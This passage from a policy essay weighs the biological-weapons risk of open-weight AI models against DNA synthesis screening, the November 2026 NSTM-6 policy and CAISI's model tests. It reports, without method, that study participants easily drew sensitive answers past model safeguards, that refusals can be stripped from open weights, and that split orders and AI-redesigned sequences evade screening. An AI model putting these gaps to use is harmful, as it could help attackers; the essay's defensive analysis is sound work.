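| Hong and colleagues | Success in a laboratory | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks |

Experts write most test questions, so the questions use the right vocabulary and include the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices evidently weren't making full use of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

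Errors also matter more in laboratory work than on a test, because one failed step can ruin the whole procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time and can't retry. The novice will finish about 11% of the time. If a model raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the novice will finish about 35% of the time. This example is simplified, since real steps aren't independent and people in the trial could retry as often as they liked. But it shows how someone can do well on most questions and still rarely finish, and how a modest improvement in advice could eventually make a large difference.

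In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how scores on the organization's tests translate into real-world risk.

### Other models, research and defense

The release of gpt-oss showed that a new open model adds little risk if equally good ones are already available, but this doesn't apply to a model well ahead of the others. Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, which was a reasonable warning in mid-2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of models despite their safeguards. An attacker who could get the same help from a closed model had little need for an open one. But companies can improve the safeguards on models they host. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that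 could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic could not have done this with an open model. As closed models get harder to misuse, an equally capable open model adds more risk than it used to.

Open weights help research. Outsiders needed them, for example, to test whether Evo 2's safeguard lasts. It is less clear that outside researchers need the weights of the most capable models. In the comments on the 2025 online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to bigger models. Companies could also give outside researchers more access to closed models, which would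 make open release less important.

The argument that open models help defenders is weaker in biology than in computing. NTIA's examples come from cybersecurity, where the person who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. Defenders who learn about a new pathogen may still need months to produce a vaccine.

### More attackers or worse attacks

Most of these arguments are about language models, which might increase the number of attackers. They apply less well to the biological models that Hopkins warns could make the worst attacks worse. NTIA recognized that biological design tools might create new information, and the argument that information is already public doesn't cover that. The need for laboratory skill is also not much of a barrier if the user is a trained scientist.

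In its comments to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins center noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the outer shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This is not evidence of a weapon, and current biological models still make unreliable predictions. For now, the risk from these models is more speculative than the risk from chatbots, though potentially much larger.

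AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, could connect the two risks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could choose biological tools and take the first steps in using them, which might let people with less expertise use such tools. Lee and colleagues recommended further tests of whether agents can design anything. SecureBio's tests also found that agents can operate protein design tools but are inconsistent when a design takes many steps.

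### The capability threshold

Many people on both sides accept that open release is reasonable for weak models and would be unacceptable for a sufficiently dangerous one. OpenAI reasoned this way when it checked that even a maliciously modified gpt-oss stayed below its High level. The two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would release a model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of a significant marginal risk before governments intervene. When the evidence is as uncertain as the laboratory trial's result, the first rule favors keeping the weights closed, while the second favors leaving the developer free to release them.

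The 2025 essay is one of the few attempts to put numbers on the threshold. Its author estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than equally capable closed models with good safeguards. The figure comes mostly from a small added chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so an extra 0.1% chance per year of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an extra chance of roughly 0.3%. The author called the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many competent people want to cause a pandemic.

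The author still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because open models help outside researchers reduce the danger of humans losing control of much more powerful AI. Without that benefit, the essay's estimates would count against release, because the author put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the other benefits were as large. The author expected release to become harmful overall once models could greatly speed up AI research, and probably also once they could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

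Open models may have reached the lower threshold, at which they significantly help amateurs. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. In the company's own trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using the model did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested treating closed models as an early warning, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. With the usual lag of six months to a year, open models should have caught up with Claude Opus 4 by about May 2026.

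But Anthropic added its safeguards because it couldn't rule out the risk, and it hadn't shown that the risk was real. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where novices gained little. Brent and McKelvey would answer that open models crossed the threshold in 2024. The most defensible reading is that the best open models have probably reached the level at which a cautious closed developer added safeguards, but that nobody has shown how much they help a novice in practice. A larger version of the laboratory trial, using a leading open model from 2026, would tell us more about that than another set of test scores.

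## Whether DNA screening and government testing can offset open release

Nobody has yet shown how much a leading open model helps a novice in a laboratory, so a safeguard that works regardless of the answer would be valuable. Synthesis screening comes closest, because the supplier can check an order whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and the customer needs the material in every case. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that AI now touches nearly every step in developing a biological weapon, but that researchers still regard synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse.

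Government testing is a less direct safeguard, since somebody still has to act on the results.

### How the November 2026 policy works

The White House's screening policy of 5 November 2026 is known as NSTM-6. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, explains how it works in its guide *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, as does NTI in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

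Suppose a university laboratory with a federal life sciences grant wants a gene 900 nucleotides long (the units of DNA and RNA). It has to buy from a company on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which the health and agriculture departments maintain. The supplier verifies the customer's identity. Because the order is at least 50 nucleotides long, the supplier also submits it to a screener that NIST has already verified. The screener checks for sequences of concern using a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains. If the order is flagged, the screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

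The laboratory might instead buy a benchtop synthesizer and make the gene itself. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. NSTM-6 also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their staff buy. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

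The 50-nucleotide threshold was already in the Biden administration's framework, which would have lowered its threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NSTM-6 mainly changes who checks compliance. Suppliers used to attest to their own, but NIST will now verify screeners and red-team both screeners and suppliers by making realistic attempts to get past them.

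This belatedly fulfills the Action Plan's promise to replace voluntary attestation with enforcement. The plan also promised data sharing between suppliers, but the reports that NTI and CITI Program describe go to federal authorities, and neither guide mentions an exchange between suppliers. A company that turns a customer away may alert the FBI but not the next company the customer tries.

### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

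NSTM-6 binds only people and institutions that take federal research money, and an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. NTI notes that the policy encourages screening of all orders but has no way to enforce this. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

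The policy is poorly suited to the worry about open models, which is largely that they might help amateurs. An amateur working alone has no federal grant to lose, so the policy can stop them only if the supplier they approach has chosen to screen every customer.

Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes suppliers will do that, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he also expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety staff. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get the money for everything it must do in a short time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

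Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out other gaps in the policy. It applies only in the United States, and its rules for benchtop synthesizers apply only to new machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require it. Scientists can also alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesized from scratch.

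*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from RAND and two organizations that develop screening tools, reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. This figure makes coverage look worse than it is because it counts small and large companies equally, and large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Still, someone trying to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen.

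Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic about American influence abroad. American customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than NSTM-6, which covers only the federally funded part. Other governments may fill some of the gap. The European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and is expected to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance.

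### Split orders and unfamiliar designs

Even a supplier that screens can miss a dangerous order. Esvelt's main technical objection to NSTM-6 is that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a red-team study in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organization with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 industry consortium members in the study.

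The consortium's members had already committed to checking customers as well as sequences, so the result shows the risk of relying on commitments that nobody verifies. It is a good argument for both NIST's red-teaming and the missing data sharing. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required ways to detect short sequences that can be joined into something dangerous. Zakaria and colleagues say that methods for screening several orders together are still at an early stage.

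Most screening compares an order with known threats, which also makes it vulnerable to AI-designed sequences. Researchers have shown that AI can redesign a protein so that it keeps its function but screening software can miss it. Major suppliers updated their software in response, but later tests found that the updated tools varied in quality and still had trouble detecting fragments of redesigned sequences.

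The claim that screening works whichever model someone used holds well for language models that help people make a known pathogen, because the pathogen's sequence doesn't depend on where the instructions came from. It holds less well for biological models that produce new designs, and those are the models Hopkins thinks could make the worst attacks worse. Customer checks still help with new designs, since they don't depend on recognizing the sequence.

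*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, 28% of suppliers would still ship it. Sentinel Bio therefore wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers those are. A public list of approved suppliers, which honest customers need, partly undermines that secrecy, although a company missing from the list may still screen.

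### The open letter and the two bills

Many leaders of the businesses that a stricter law would affect support such a law. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

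An AI company gives up little by supporting a rule that another industry will have to follow. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence that the rule is workable, though these makers also have something to gain. Responsible suppliers now compete with companies that skip the checks, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

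Congress has two bipartisan bills before it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. H.R. 10197 followed in the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

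NTI wants sponsors to combine their bills into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would gain explicit authority to test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise. But NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so binding rules for private buyers would probably not exist before 2028.

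### What CAISI measured in 2026

CAISI published assessments of three leading Chinese open-weight models between May and July 2026.

| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Compared with leading US models | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months behind | No test reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July | General and cyber abilities, security, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about 6 months earlier | Willingness to answer and level of detail |
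| Kimi K3 | 23 July | Cyber only, with the UK AI Security Institute | Significantly behind; no figure in months | No test reported |

Independent testing adds information beyond developers' own claims. According to DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026), using some non-public tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

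Biology got much less attention, and only CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of responses to sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless advice could have received the same score as one that gave expert help.

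The test also measured refusals, the safeguard that someone with the weights can most easily remove. CAISI acknowledges this and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI had tested versions of gpt-oss without refusals, but CAISI did not do the same for the model it evaluated.

None of the three assessments therefore shows whether a model could help cause a pandemic, which is Hopkins's main question. The published tests start from general ability, cyberattacks and refusals, whereas she proposed starting from the worst outcomes. The public record doesn't show how these models compare on biological risk, though CAISI may have run biological tests that it kept private. There are good reasons not to publish a detailed account of where a freely available model is most dangerous.

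The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, and in a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Trump's June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of developing classified cyber tests.

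### What a test can change

CAISI and its British counterpart published their Kimi K3 findings four days before the planned release of the weights, but neither could have stopped the Chinese company from releasing them. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks after the model did, when people had already downloaded the weights.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the government has some influence over how Americans use a foreign model. NIST can write testing standards. It can't make them binding, but other agencies can write them into contracts, as they did with an earlier NIST standard for defense contractors. The Commerce Department could also bar American companies from hosting particular Chinese models. Such a ban might have a wide effect, because the leading open models need powerful hardware (CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-center chips), so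 many people will use a hosted copy. But neither measure would affect a copy that someone runs privately.

Tests of closed models are more useful because they can serve as the early warning that NTIA suggested. If open models stay six to eight months behind, they will match the best closed models of December 2026 between about June and August 2027. Officials who test those closed models now will learn roughly what anyone will be able to download next summer, and could use the time to improve screening software or prepare hospitals. That time is short, though, and NSTM-6 will not be in full force until October 2027, after open models would have caught up.

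Developers could provide some of the warning themselves, but few do. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most existing tests suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed "proportional evaluation", a set of testing practices for open models, and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria, and most met none. If developers don't do this testing before release, governments and outside researchers have to do it afterward.

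Those outsiders can't test every model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how the number of open models and the computing power needed to fine-tune them make it hard to check each one's behavior after tampering. Even sites that distribute models have trouble finding the ones that violate their policies. A sensible program would focus on the few most capable models, which is close to what Hopkins recommends for biology.

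Funding also limits government testing. Just Security argues that CAISI is underfunded for its current duties and estimates that a robust program, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. CAISI is part of NIST, which must also write the screening standards, verify the screeners and red-team the suppliers. A budget shortfall at NIST could therefore weaken both DNA screening and government testing.

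### Depending on the remaining layers

Zakaria and colleagues compare biosecurity to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Controls on AI design tools, sequence screening, customer checks, export controls, oversight within institutions and disease surveillance all have gaps, but an attacker has to get past every layer. They argue that raising the minimum standard among many suppliers can do more good than perfecting the checks at a few.

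Suppose an attacker faces three independent layers of defense, each of which stops 70% of attempts. About 2.7% of attempts get through all three. If open release removes the safeguards on the AI model, 9% get through the other two. To bring the figure back to 2.7%, each remaining layer would have to stop about 84% of attempts. These numbers are invented, and real layers are not independent, since a weak supplier may neglect customer checks as well as sequence checks. Still, the example illustrates how much screening would have to improve to make up for a lost layer, and its reach is now limited mostly to buyers with federal grants.

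By the same calculation, the loss might be small. If the safeguards on closed models stop only 10% of attempts, removing them barely changes the total, though the loss grows as companies improve those safeguards.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.
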